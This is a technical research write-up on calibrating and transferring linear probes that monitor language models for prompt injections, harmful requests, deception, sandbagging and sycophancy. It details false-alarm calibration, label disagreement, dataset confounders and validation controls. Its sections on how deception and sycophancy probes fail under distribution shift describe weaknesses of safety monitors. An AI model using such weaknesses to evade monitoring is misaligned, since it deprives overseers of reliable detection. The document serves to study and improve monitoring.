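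Many monitors need a false-alarm target well below 5%, because unsafe prompts are rare in ordinary traffic. Alpman and Altun's transferred probe for prompt injections caught 85% of attacks on xTRam1 with 1% false alarms. If 1% of prompts were attacks, only 46% of its alarms would be genuine, and if 0.1% were attacks, only 8% would be. At a 1% target, the stricter rule requires at least 299 benign prompts, more than XSTest contains.

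### Choosing the calibration prompts

Unlabelled traffic from the target model can supply calibration prompts, but some of it may be unsafe. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), such contamination usually makes the threshold too high. Suppose the threshold is the sixth-highest of 125 calibration scores, and the top three come from unsafe prompts. The threshold is then only the third-highest score among the 122 benign prompts, and the expected false-alarm rate falls from 4.8% to 3/123, or 2.4%. The probe also misses more unsafe prompts. If the unsafe prompts tend to score below the benign ones, contamination can instead push the false-alarm rate above the target.

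The benign prompts also have to match the traffic that the probe will see, which a large calibration set doesn't ensure. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT model on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on legitimate SpamAssassin emails, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. Smaller changes can also raise the rate. Gao used 100 benign cases to set a threshold for agent attacks with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases) on different user tasks from the same benchmark. If both sets came from the same distribution, this would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

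Replacing the model changes the scores even if the traffic stays the same. Bista and colleagues therefore advise freezing the new scoring system, then scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples and calculating a new threshold before deployment. For a transferred probe, this means fixing the target model, the layer, the map and any averaging over source models before calibrating, since changing any of them can alter the scores.

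## Failures that more prompts of the same kind do not cure

More labelled prompts reduce the sampling noise in a probe's direction, but they don't help if the correct labels differ between models, if the probe relies on peculiarities of its training dataset, or if the target model represents the concept differently. Each of these problems lowers the transferred probe's AUROC, as does a shortage of prompts, so the causes are easy to confuse.

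### When the label depends on the model

Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model reading it, but whether a prompt causes sycophancy does. Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt positive for sycophancy if the model switched its answer to match the user's stated view, so each model had its own labels for the same prompts. They used 300 training and 300 test prompts with four Qwen and Gemma models.

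Transferred logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.82 for native ones, a retention of about 39%. Mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71, a retention of about 74%. On the study's four main tasks, mean-difference probes retained at least 86%.

Models differ greatly in how often they abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Llama model did so in 47% to 73% of cases, depending on the language and the benchmark. A Qwen model did so mostly in English, and in only 10% to 25% of cases in Japanese, while a GPT model resisted the pressure in every language. Labels based on one model's behavior would often be wrong for another.

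### Separating label disagreement from transfer loss

Alpman and Altun computed four AUROCs for each pair of models:

- **a:** the source probe on the source's activations, with the source's labels
- **b:** the same scores as in a, but with the target's labels
- **c:** the transferred probe on the target's activations, with the target's labels
- **d:** the native probe on the target's activations, with the target's labels

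The total loss is then

d − c = (d − a) + (a − b) + (b − c)

The term d − a compares how easy sycophancy is to detect in the two models. It averages to zero over all pairs because every model is the source as often as it is the target. Only the labels change between a and b, so a − b is the loss from label disagreement. The labels stay the same between b and c but the scores change, so b − c is the loss from transferring the direction to the target.

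Suppose the source probe scores four prompts 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the source model gives in on the first two. The AUROC is 1. If the target model gives in on the first and third instead, the same scores have an AUROC of 3/4 on the target's labels. If the transferred probe also reverses the order of the last two prompts, the AUROC falls to 1/2. If the target's native probe has an AUROC of 1, the total loss is 1/2, of which 1/4 comes from the change in labels and 1/4 from the change in direction.

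These are the averages over the 12 pairs of real models:

| Test prompts | Probe | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Loss from labels | Loss from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Mean difference | 0.781 | 0.707 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.624 | 0.126 | 0.071 |
| User opposes both models | Mean difference | 0.913 | 0.798 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.527 | 0.193 | 0.188 |

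The last two rows cover only prompts where the user's view opposes the answer both models would otherwise give. On these prompts, label disagreement accounts for 98% of the mean-difference probe's loss and about half of the logistic probe's.

The two models' labels agree on 70% of these prompts, but about 59% would agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Here κ is (0.70 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

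Over all 300 prompts, κ is 0.53. This set includes many prompts where the model already shares the user's view. The model has no answer to switch on these, so they are easy negatives. On the full set, label disagreement accounts for only 31% of the mean-difference probe's loss, and the probe's direction accounts for the other 69%. This may be because the probe also has to recognise whether the user disagrees with the model, and that part of the signal may transfer less well. The split is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the direction loss of 0.001 to 0.101 and only 32 claims in the dataset.

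More source labels would help the probe predict when the source model gives in. But even if the map reproduced the source probe's scores exactly, the mean-difference probe would reach only 0.80 on the prompts where the user opposes both models, well below the native probe's 0.91. Closing that gap requires labels from the target. For sycophancy, these can be collected without human labeling by running the target with and without the user's opinion and checking whether its answer changes.

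### When the probe learns the dataset

Probes can also fail without being transferred between models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that detect deceptive answers in Llama-3.3-70B. A study posted on a forum in August 2026 tested the same approach on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo's datasets: 287 role-playing dialogues, 171 about insider trading and 932 about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

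On new examples from the training dataset, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273 in all five models. If the probe directions were merely noisy, some AUROCs would be above 0.5 and others below. The consistent reversal suggests a systematic difference between the datasets. Format is one candidate, because the role-playing answers are free text and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Even the smallest model separated the sandbagging examples almost perfectly, which also suggests that superficial cues reveal the label.

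All five models in the study read answers that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the probes weren't detecting the small models' own deception. *Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Deception probes carried from one prompt format to another within a model family had an average AUROC of 0.873, although part of the transfer between formats and families depended on the structure of the prompts.

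A sycophancy probe can weaken when the user applies pressure in a different way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The probe ranked reworded versions perfectly, even with questions from a new dataset. When the user instead challenged the model's answer in a follow-up message, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. Accuracy fell to about 50% because the old threshold no longer fitted the scores.

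A probe can reverse true and false on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

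One explanation is that the early-layer probes detect whether the words of a statement belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link Paris with France, so such a probe would score both highly. On statements without "not", it is indistinguishable from a probe that detects truth, so adding more of these statements would not reveal the mistake.

### Why a larger sample makes the wrong direction more precise

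Suppose the true mean difference in a dataset is g + q, where g is the part that reflects the concept in general and q is peculiar to the dataset. If g and q are at right angles, the earlier formula for the mean-difference probe extends to

cosine with g ≈ ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + ‖q‖² + 4 tr Σ / n)

Only the last term shrinks as the number of prompts n grows, so the probe converges to g + q and the error from q remains.

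For example, let g have length 3 and q length 4, and let activations within each class have variance 1 in 50 directions:

| | 50 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two estimates | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Cosine with g | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AUROC on the same dataset | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| AUROC where q is absent | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AUROC where q is reversed | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With 100 times as many prompts, the direction becomes almost perfectly stable but hardly gets closer to g. On a dataset where the peculiar feature occurs with the opposite label, the larger sample makes the probe slightly worse. Neither the AUROC on the training dataset nor the split-half cosine reveals the problem.

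Testing the source probe on a second labelled dataset can reveal such a failure before any transfer. If the probe fails on that dataset in the source model, a better map to the target model won't fix it.

### Training on several datasets

Combining datasets can reduce q. If k datasets share g but their peculiar parts are unrelated and equally long, averaging their mean differences divides ‖q‖² by k. In the example, 50 prompts spread over three datasets give a cosine with g of about 0.70, versus 0.60 for 5,000 prompts from one dataset. The benefit disappears if all the datasets have the same peculiarity.

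Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared the two approaches on real models. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers, either on TruthfulQA alone or on several datasets, and tested them on datasets absent from training. The last two columns are average AUROCs over SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (fact-checking):

| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Others, trained on TruthfulQA | Others, trained on several datasets |
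|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The TruthfulQA probes did even worse on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark with a different question format, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 to 0.99, so the information was present. But the directions from the two datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

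Joint training raised the average by 0.11 to 0.41 in the five larger models but by at most 0.05 in the GPT-2 family. This is partly because GPT-2 models represent correctness less clearly. GPT-2 probes trained separately on each test dataset averaged only about 0.65. That is well above the 0.50 from joint training, so the less clear representation explains only part of the shortfall. The GPT-2 models are both smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, and Cho and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two differences.

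A different fitting rule also helped, though less. Cho and colleagues used the labels to find the five dimensions most related to correctness, then fitted the probe using only those five. In Qwen2-7B, this raised the AUROC of TruthfulQA probes on the three other datasets by 0.10 to 0.14 over probes that used the full activation. Training on several datasets added about another 0.25.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each dataset had about 1,200 examples or more, and probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, and did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false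 statement.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one, so a shared direction does exist. This is weaker evidence than Cho and colleagues' test provides, because the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on. It might still fail on other kinds.

Ying and colleagues could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would work on another dataset. They compared it with a probe trained on that dataset, using

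w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the two directions and Σ is here the covariance of all the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine predicts less well because it also counts the many directions that barely affect the scores. The prediction is less useful for a completely new dataset, because training the second probe requires labels from it.

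### When the models represent the concept differently

Even with suitable labels and varied data, two models may organise a concept differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions, and all had AUROCs above 0.90. Testing each probe on the other kind lowered the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who tested only Gemma might conclude that one dataset covers both kinds, which would be wrong for Llama.

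Small models from different families can be hard to map onto each other at all. The small solo project mentioned earlier compared models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using an index of how similarly two models arrange the same texts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The index averaged only 0.05 to 0.11 between families, compared with about 0.6 between two Llama models.

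The project transferred probes from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B with linear maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. The transferred probes recognised sports news with an accuracy of 0.713 and toxicity with an accuracy of 0.636, but sentiment stayed at chance, which is 0.5. Maps fitted on the news texts themselves did worse, with an accuracy of 0.502. Texts from the task usually improve a map, so the project's fitting method may be part of the problem.

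Cho and colleagues also got poor results when transferring probes between models. After they projected GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B to a common number of dimensions, transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48. Within the GPT-2 family, a probe from the smallest model reached 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. Transfer from GPT-2 Medium to the smallest model was at chance.

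### From a base model to its successors

Transfer is much easier when one model descends from the other. Tsatsos used XSTest prompts to train probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged, at the same layer, to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on answers from its larger reasoning model R1.

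Copying a probe's numbers fails between unrelated models, but a successor starts from the base model's weights, so its coordinates can keep much of their meaning. On new types of XSTest prompts, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, from base values of 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The accuracy held up even though the mean-difference direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only change and activations varied equally in all directions, the separation between the classes would shrink in proportion to the cosine of the angle, as in the earlier worked example. At 35 degrees, the probe would keep 82% of that separation. The native probe on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, so a 35-degree rotation should lower it to about 0.89. The transferred probe reached 0.897.

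Across the four distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's direction, where it can't affect the scores. Prompts were also slightly easier to classify in the distilled models than in the base models, which offset some of the loss. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Directions for labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models.

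A successful transfer also preserves the probe's mistakes. On OR-Bench, the base probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts. Before transfer, their AUROC on OR-Bench was only 0.67 to 0.84, and the Llama probe's AUROC was just 0.03 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. The probes had partly learned to detect alarming language, and they still did so on the distilled models.

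Concepts may be less stable when later training targets them. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. They trained and tested each probe on the same model, so the result isn't a direct test of transfer to a successor, but it suggests that success with harmful requests may not extend to sycophancy.

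### Why the results differ so much

The solo project and Tsatsos's study differ in almost every respect:

| | Small-model project | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the models | Different families | Base model and successor |
| Size | About 2 billion parameters | 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Method | Linear map between layers chosen for similarity | Same layer, no map |
| Concepts | News topic, toxicity, sentiment | Harmful requests |
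| Measure | Accuracy | AUROC |
| Pairs tested | 1 across families | 8 |

Probes transferred well between families at 4 to 12 billion parameters, so good transfer doesn't require shared ancestry, even though that is the most obvious explanation for the contrast. The small models may represent concepts less consistently, or the maps may have been poor. Accuracy could also exaggerate the contrast, because it depends on the threshold. This effect can be large, as with the sycophancy probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.8 but an accuracy of about 50%.

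No test has isolated the effects of ancestry and size. A test could do so by comparing related and unrelated models at several sizes, using the same texts, the same type of map and AUROC throughout.

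## Designing a concept dataset for stable transfer

Good prompts can stop a probe from learning the peculiarities of its training data and make its direction stable with fewer labels, but they can't make two models represent a concept in the same way. A team should choose the number of prompts late in the process, because flawed prompts can make a small dataset look sufficient.

### Defining the concept and its near misses

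A near miss is a text that resembles the concept without being an example of it. A text expressing admiration for a rival's success, for instance, is a near miss for envy. If the dataset contains no near misses, a probe that detects any mention of a rival's success fits the labels as well as one that detects envy.

The definition comes first because it determines which texts are near misses. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they drafted a definition, had a language model that had not seen it generate examples, and labelled the examples independently. They then added anything their labels depended on that the draft lacked, and removed features that did not matter. After two or three rounds, they had defined envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage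 that the subject lacks and wants.

They told the generating model to make negative examples irrelevant to the concept, so near misses appear only by chance. XSTest includes them systematically. Its safe prompts fall into ten types, including figurative language, words with a second meaning, definitions and historical events, and each type has unsafe counterparts with the same alarming words. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work for *AXBENCH*, a benchmark covering 500 concepts. A language model listed words related to each concept, picked out those with several meanings, and wrote texts that used them in an unrelated sense.

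People also need to agree on the labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues had four annotators label about 400 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement score was 0.75 for both concepts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o then labelled the full datasets. On texts that also had human labels, it matched them 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the concept.

Wrong labels increase the number of prompts needed for the same stability. If a random 8% of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured difference between the class averages shrinks to 84% of its true length. By the earlier cosine formula, the dataset then needs about 1.4 times as many prompts.

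### Writing prompts in matched pairs

Each positive prompt should have a negative partner with the same topic, form and length, so that a probe can't use these to tell the two apart.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from English books on Project Gutenberg as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the passage's sentence structure. In one pair for the concept of ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. They kept a pair only if the labelling step gave its two texts opposite labels.

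Pairing also reduces sampling noise. Let c be the correlation between the two members of a pair in how their activations deviate from their class averages. The difference within a pair then has a total variance of 2(1 − c) tr Σ. Averaging over n/2 pairs gives the mean difference an expected squared error of

4(1 − c) tr Σ / n

instead of 4 tr Σ / n. If c is 0.5, matched pairs give the same stability as twice as many unmatched prompts.

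Length needs a separate check, because it can predict the label even when the classes have nearly equal average lengths. In Alpman and Altun's hh-rlhf data, harmful requests average 72.9 characters and benign ones 72.6, and a classifier given only the length scored 0.47, where 0.5 is guessing. The averages in their MATH-500 data are also close (154.2 and 153.5), yet the length-only classifier scored 0.60 to 0.63. The native probe's AUROC on that task is only about 0.79, so length could account for a noticeable part of its performance. Before their main experiments, Alpman and Altun also discarded early versions of their datasets in which the length or the template revealed the label.

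### Varying templates and sources

Prompts from the same template share wording and structure, so each new one adds less information than a fresh prompt would. Suppose each template supplies m prompts, all with the same label, and ρ is the correlation between their deviations from the class average. The dataset is then worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people in each neighbourhood.

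With 300 prompts from 30 templates and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the effective number of prompts is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 30 / 0.5 = 60. Spreading the 300 prompts over 60 templates raises the effective number to 100.

The penalty is smaller if each template supplies equal numbers of positives and negatives. Anything the template adds to both classes then cancels out of the mean difference, as it does in matched pairs, leaving only effects that differ between the template's positives and negatives.

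Every author, website or generating model should likewise contribute to both classes. The training data in *AXBENCH* do not follow this rule, since GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. For a coding concept, the classes also differ in genre, because the positives answer coding instructions while 85% of the negatives answer instructions about something else. A probe could therefore succeed partly by detecting the author or the genre.

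Abdelwahab and colleagues instead changed the setting every five examples, rotating through eleven that included the workplace, sports and social media. But a single model wrote all the texts from nearly the same instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the examples may still follow one distribution. Using several independent sources is safer, which fits the earlier finding that joint training improves probes on unfamiliar datasets.

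### Giving both classes the same vocabulary

If certain words occur only in the positives, a probe can detect the words instead of the concept. Removing pairs that contain the obvious words is a weak remedy. Abdelwahab and colleagues removed every ambition pair that contained a word beginning with "ambit" or "aspir". A probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's initial token embeddings, before any layer had related the words to each other, was still 87% accurate. A probe on the last token's activation halfway through the model was 91% accurate.

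Averaging word embeddings may be enough to detect a concept in a short text. This is also a concern for anyone designing a dataset, because the average ignores word order, which means that most of the labels were predictable from word choice alone.

Negative prompts work better when they use the same words as the positive ones. Tsatsos found that on XSTest, a classifier based on single words had an AUROC of 0.68, and the best text-only classifier, which counts short sequences of characters, reached 0.73. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 on the same prompts, so they were detecting more than vocabulary.

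*AXBENCH* includes such negatives in its test data but not in its training data. A word-count classifier still had an average AUROC of 0.914 on the test data, not far below the mean-difference probes' 0.942. Wu and colleagues attribute the classifier's success to statistical biases in text generated by language models.

A probe may learn more than vocabulary even when vocabulary is enough to separate its training data. On the xTRam1 prompt injection dataset, Alpman and Altun's word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996, slightly above the transferred probe's 0.990. They then wrote 100 benign prompts containing words typical of attacks, on subjects from databases to law and history. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the word-count classifier flagged 22% of these prompts, a classifier based on the small text-embedding model MiniLM flagged 43%, and the transferred probe flagged none.

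Adding 100 harmless words to each attack lowered MiniLM's recall by 84 percentage points but the probe's by only 3. The xTRam1 scores alone could not have shown this difference between the probe and the text classifiers. The test prompts were synthetic, so real traffic might be harder.

### Keeping related prompts together

A team should keep all prompts from the same pair, template or question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the test score partly reflects how closely the probe fits related training prompts.

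Alpman and Altun kept all answers to the same TruthfulQA question together. They also removed near-duplicates from xTRam1, using a cut-off of 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The 392 remaining prompts have no near-duplicates among themselves or in the test set. Tsatsos held out whole types of XSTest prompt along with their unsafe counterparts, because both contain the same alarming words. This combined the 18 types into eight groups.

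Splitting prompts from the same template across both halves also inflates the split-half cosine. For the 300 prompts from 30 templates, assuming tr Σ / ‖Δμ‖² is 2 (roughly its value for TruthfulQA), the two directions have a cosine of about 0.77 when each template stays within one half. The cosine rises to 0.98 when each template's ten prompts are divided between the halves, because both directions then contain the same accidental features of the templates.

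### Holding back data from another source

Even a well-grouped test set comes from the same writers and writing process as the training data. The team therefore needs a second labelled set, written by other people or collected elsewhere, that it doesn't use for any design decision.

Results on the second set can change the conclusion about a probe. Tsatsos's probes outperformed the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, with the largest model at 0.20. On data from deepset, the word-count classifier that scored 0.996 on xTRam1 dropped to 0.59, while Alpman and Altun's transferred logistic probe reached 0.85.

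This set must also be large enough to show a meaningful difference. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.025, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to rank two good probes.

### Choosing the number of prompts with a pilot

A small pilot can indicate how large the full dataset should be. The team divides the pilot into two halves of n_h prompts, keeping related prompts together, and trains a mean-difference probe on each half. If the two directions have a cosine of r, the formula for the cosine between two independent estimates gives the ratio κ = tr Σ / ‖Δμ‖²:

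κ = (n_h / 4)(1/r − 1)

Two probes trained on separate sets of n prompts should then reach a target cosine r* when

n = 4κr* / (1 − r*)

For hh-rlhf, halves of 150 prompts had a cosine of 0.974, so κ is 37.5 × 0.0267, or 1.0. A target of 0.95 then requires 4 × 1.0 × 0.95 / 0.05, or about 76 prompts. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | κ | n for r* = 0.90 | n for r* = 0.95 | n for r* = 0.99 | Prompts in the training set |
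|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.7 | 24 | 51 | 264 | 200 |
| hh-rlhf | 1.0 | 36 | 76 | 396 | 300 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 74 | 156 | 815 | 300 |
| MATH-500 | 3.8 | 136 | 288 | 1,499 | 108 |

Alpman and Altun measured the cosines but didn't calculate these sample sizes. The sample sizes are estimates and apply only to mean-difference probes. Psychologists use an equivalent rule, the Spearman–Brown formula, to decide how many questions a test needs.

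A target of 0.95 puts each direction about 13 degrees from the true mean difference. Raising the target to 0.99 takes five times as many prompts, which is rarely worthwhile for transfer because the differences between models are usually much larger than the remaining noise.

The *AXBENCH* training sets have 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. For concepts like hh-rlhf, TruthfulQA and MATH-500, the formula gives cosines of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 at that size. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 6 to 144 for ten concepts, using a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering. Performance eventually levelled off, but detection in the larger of their two models showed no clear trend.

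They also fitted a linear map between the two Gemma models, using directions that this method had learned for thousands of concepts. On 500 concepts left out of the fit, directions mapped into the larger model had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.966 for directions trained there. Directions mapped into the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.965 for directions trained there. Both models are from the same family, and transfer between families could be harder.

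The pilot estimate can go wrong in several ways:

- **Cosines near 1 are imprecise guides.** If the true cosine for hh-rlhf were 0.964 or 0.984 instead of 0.974, the estimate would be 106 or 46 prompts instead of 76. Averaging over many random splits helps, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative pilot.
- **Scattered templates make the estimate too low.** In the example with 30 templates, a cosine of 0.98 leads to an estimate of 67 prompts. The properly grouped split leads to about 840, if each template still supplies ten.
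- **Other fitting rules need more data.** Lightly shrunk probes are far less stable than mean-difference ones, so the team should measure their cosine at several sample sizes instead of relying on the formula.
- **A confounder makes the estimate too low.** A confounder is an irrelevant feature that goes along with the label. It lengthens the mean difference and so reduces κ. In the earlier example with a general part of length 3 and a dataset-specific part of length 4, the formula gives 152 prompts. Without the dataset-specific part, it gives 422.

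The last problem is the main reason to run the text-only checks on the pilot before calculating n.

### Shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then retrained them on control labels, where each distinct word had one random label everywhere it appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can score well only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

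*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control as too unlike natural language. Under it, "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, so the best strategy would be to memorise every word's label.

For a yes-or-no concept, researchers usually shuffle the labels of the training prompts and test the probe on the real labels. When Abdelwahab and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer of all seven models. An average clearly above chance would mean that information from the test set had leaked into the procedure, for example because someone used it to choose the layer.

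A single shuffle can be misleading because, by chance, the shuffled labels agree with the real ones slightly more or less than half the time. If the concept accounts for much of the variation in activations, even this small imbalance can produce a probe that ranks most prompts correctly, or most of them backwards. In a simple model with κ = 1 and 50 equally varying directions, half of all shuffles would give an AUROC above 0.94 or below 0.06.

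The team should therefore average the results over many shuffles, or shuffle the test labels too, which keeps individual results near 0.5. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions as controls for mean-difference probes. It scales each comparison by the spread of the control scores, because the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages.

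A team can also adapt Hewitt and Liang's idea of one random label per word to test the train-test split. The team gives each template a random label, trains a probe on one side of the split and tests it on the other. If the probe predicts these labels better than chance, related prompts are probably on both sides.

A probe that detects only a confounder can still have high selectivity, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the confounder as well. This would happen, for example, if the positive examples were longer and the probe detected only length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely represents the property, which is too strong a conclusion if the data contain a confounder.

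A more specific control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this to probes that predict success from a model's internal states. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling within each position preserves these rates but randomises which states are labelled successful. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with average AUROC margins of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

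The groups in a concept dataset could be topics, sources or ranges of length. If the prompts come in matched pairs, randomly swapping the labels within each pair controls for everything the two prompts share.

### Reading the other checks together

The word-count and length-only classifiers should use the same split as the probe. If word counts do as well as the probe, the dataset can't show whether the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Tsatsos reports that Wang and colleagues found that word-count classifiers matched probes for malicious requests, and that both failed on new kinds of data. The remedy is to add negative examples that use the same vocabulary as the positive ones. If length alone predicts the label, the pairs should be matched more closely in length.

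The split-half cosine, the second dataset and the target models are most informative in combination:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low split-half cosine | Too few independent prompts, or too little shrinkage | Add new templates, or use the mean difference |
| High split-half cosine, but poor AUROC on the second dataset | A confounder, or a different definition of the concept | Compare the labels, then add sources |
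| Good AUROC on both datasets, but poor transfer to every target | A poor map or an unsuitable layer | Change the anchor texts or the layer |
| Good transfer to one target but not another, while native probes work on both | A poor map for that pair, or a different representation of the concept | Try other anchors, or train a native probe |
| Poor native probe on one target | A concept that is hard to read linearly at that layer | Try other layers |

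Because both halves of a dataset share its confounders, a high split-half cosine is never evidence that the probe has learned the right concept.

Testing a second target model, preferably from another family, helps distinguish a general problem with the probe from a problem with one pair of models.

### One concept from pilot to transfer test

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to detect requests to track another person without their knowledge. The near misses include tracking one's own phone, sharing a location by agreement, following a parcel and looking for hidden trackers.

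For the pilot, the team writes 30 scenarios with two pairs of prompts each, for a total of 120 prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt is a question about how to track an ex's phone without her finding out, and the negative prompt is about how to track one's own phone without draining the battery. The team keeps all four prompts from a scenario together in every split.

In the first draft of the dataset, a word-count classifier has an AUROC of 0.81 on unseen scenarios, because "secretly" and "notice" occur almost only in the positive prompts. The split-half cosine is 0.88 with 60 prompts per half. The formula gives κ = 15 × (1/0.88 − 1) ≈ 2.0 and suggests about 155 prompts would be enough.

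The team rewrites the negatives to use the same words as the positives, as in a request to plan a birthday trip secretly. The word-count classifier's score falls to 0.58, and length alone scores 0.51. The split-half cosine also falls, to 0.80. The first draft looked more stable only because both halves contained the same words that distinguished positives from negatives. κ is now 15 × 0.25 = 3.75, so a target of 0.95 requires 285 prompts.

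The team writes 300 prompts from 75 scenarios, again with two pairs per scenario so that the pilot's estimate still applies. With 150 prompts per half, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91, and the team measures 0.90. The average AUROC with shuffled training and test labels is 0.50.

People who haven't seen the scenarios write 100 positive and 100 negative requests for the second dataset. The source probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen scenarios and 0.89 on these requests, where a baseline using word counts reaches only 0.60. The probe therefore clearly detects more than the team's own phrasing.

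The team then transfers the probe to two models from different families, using unlabelled mixed texts as anchors, and tests it on the outside requests:

| Target | Transferred AUROC | Native AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.88 | 53% |

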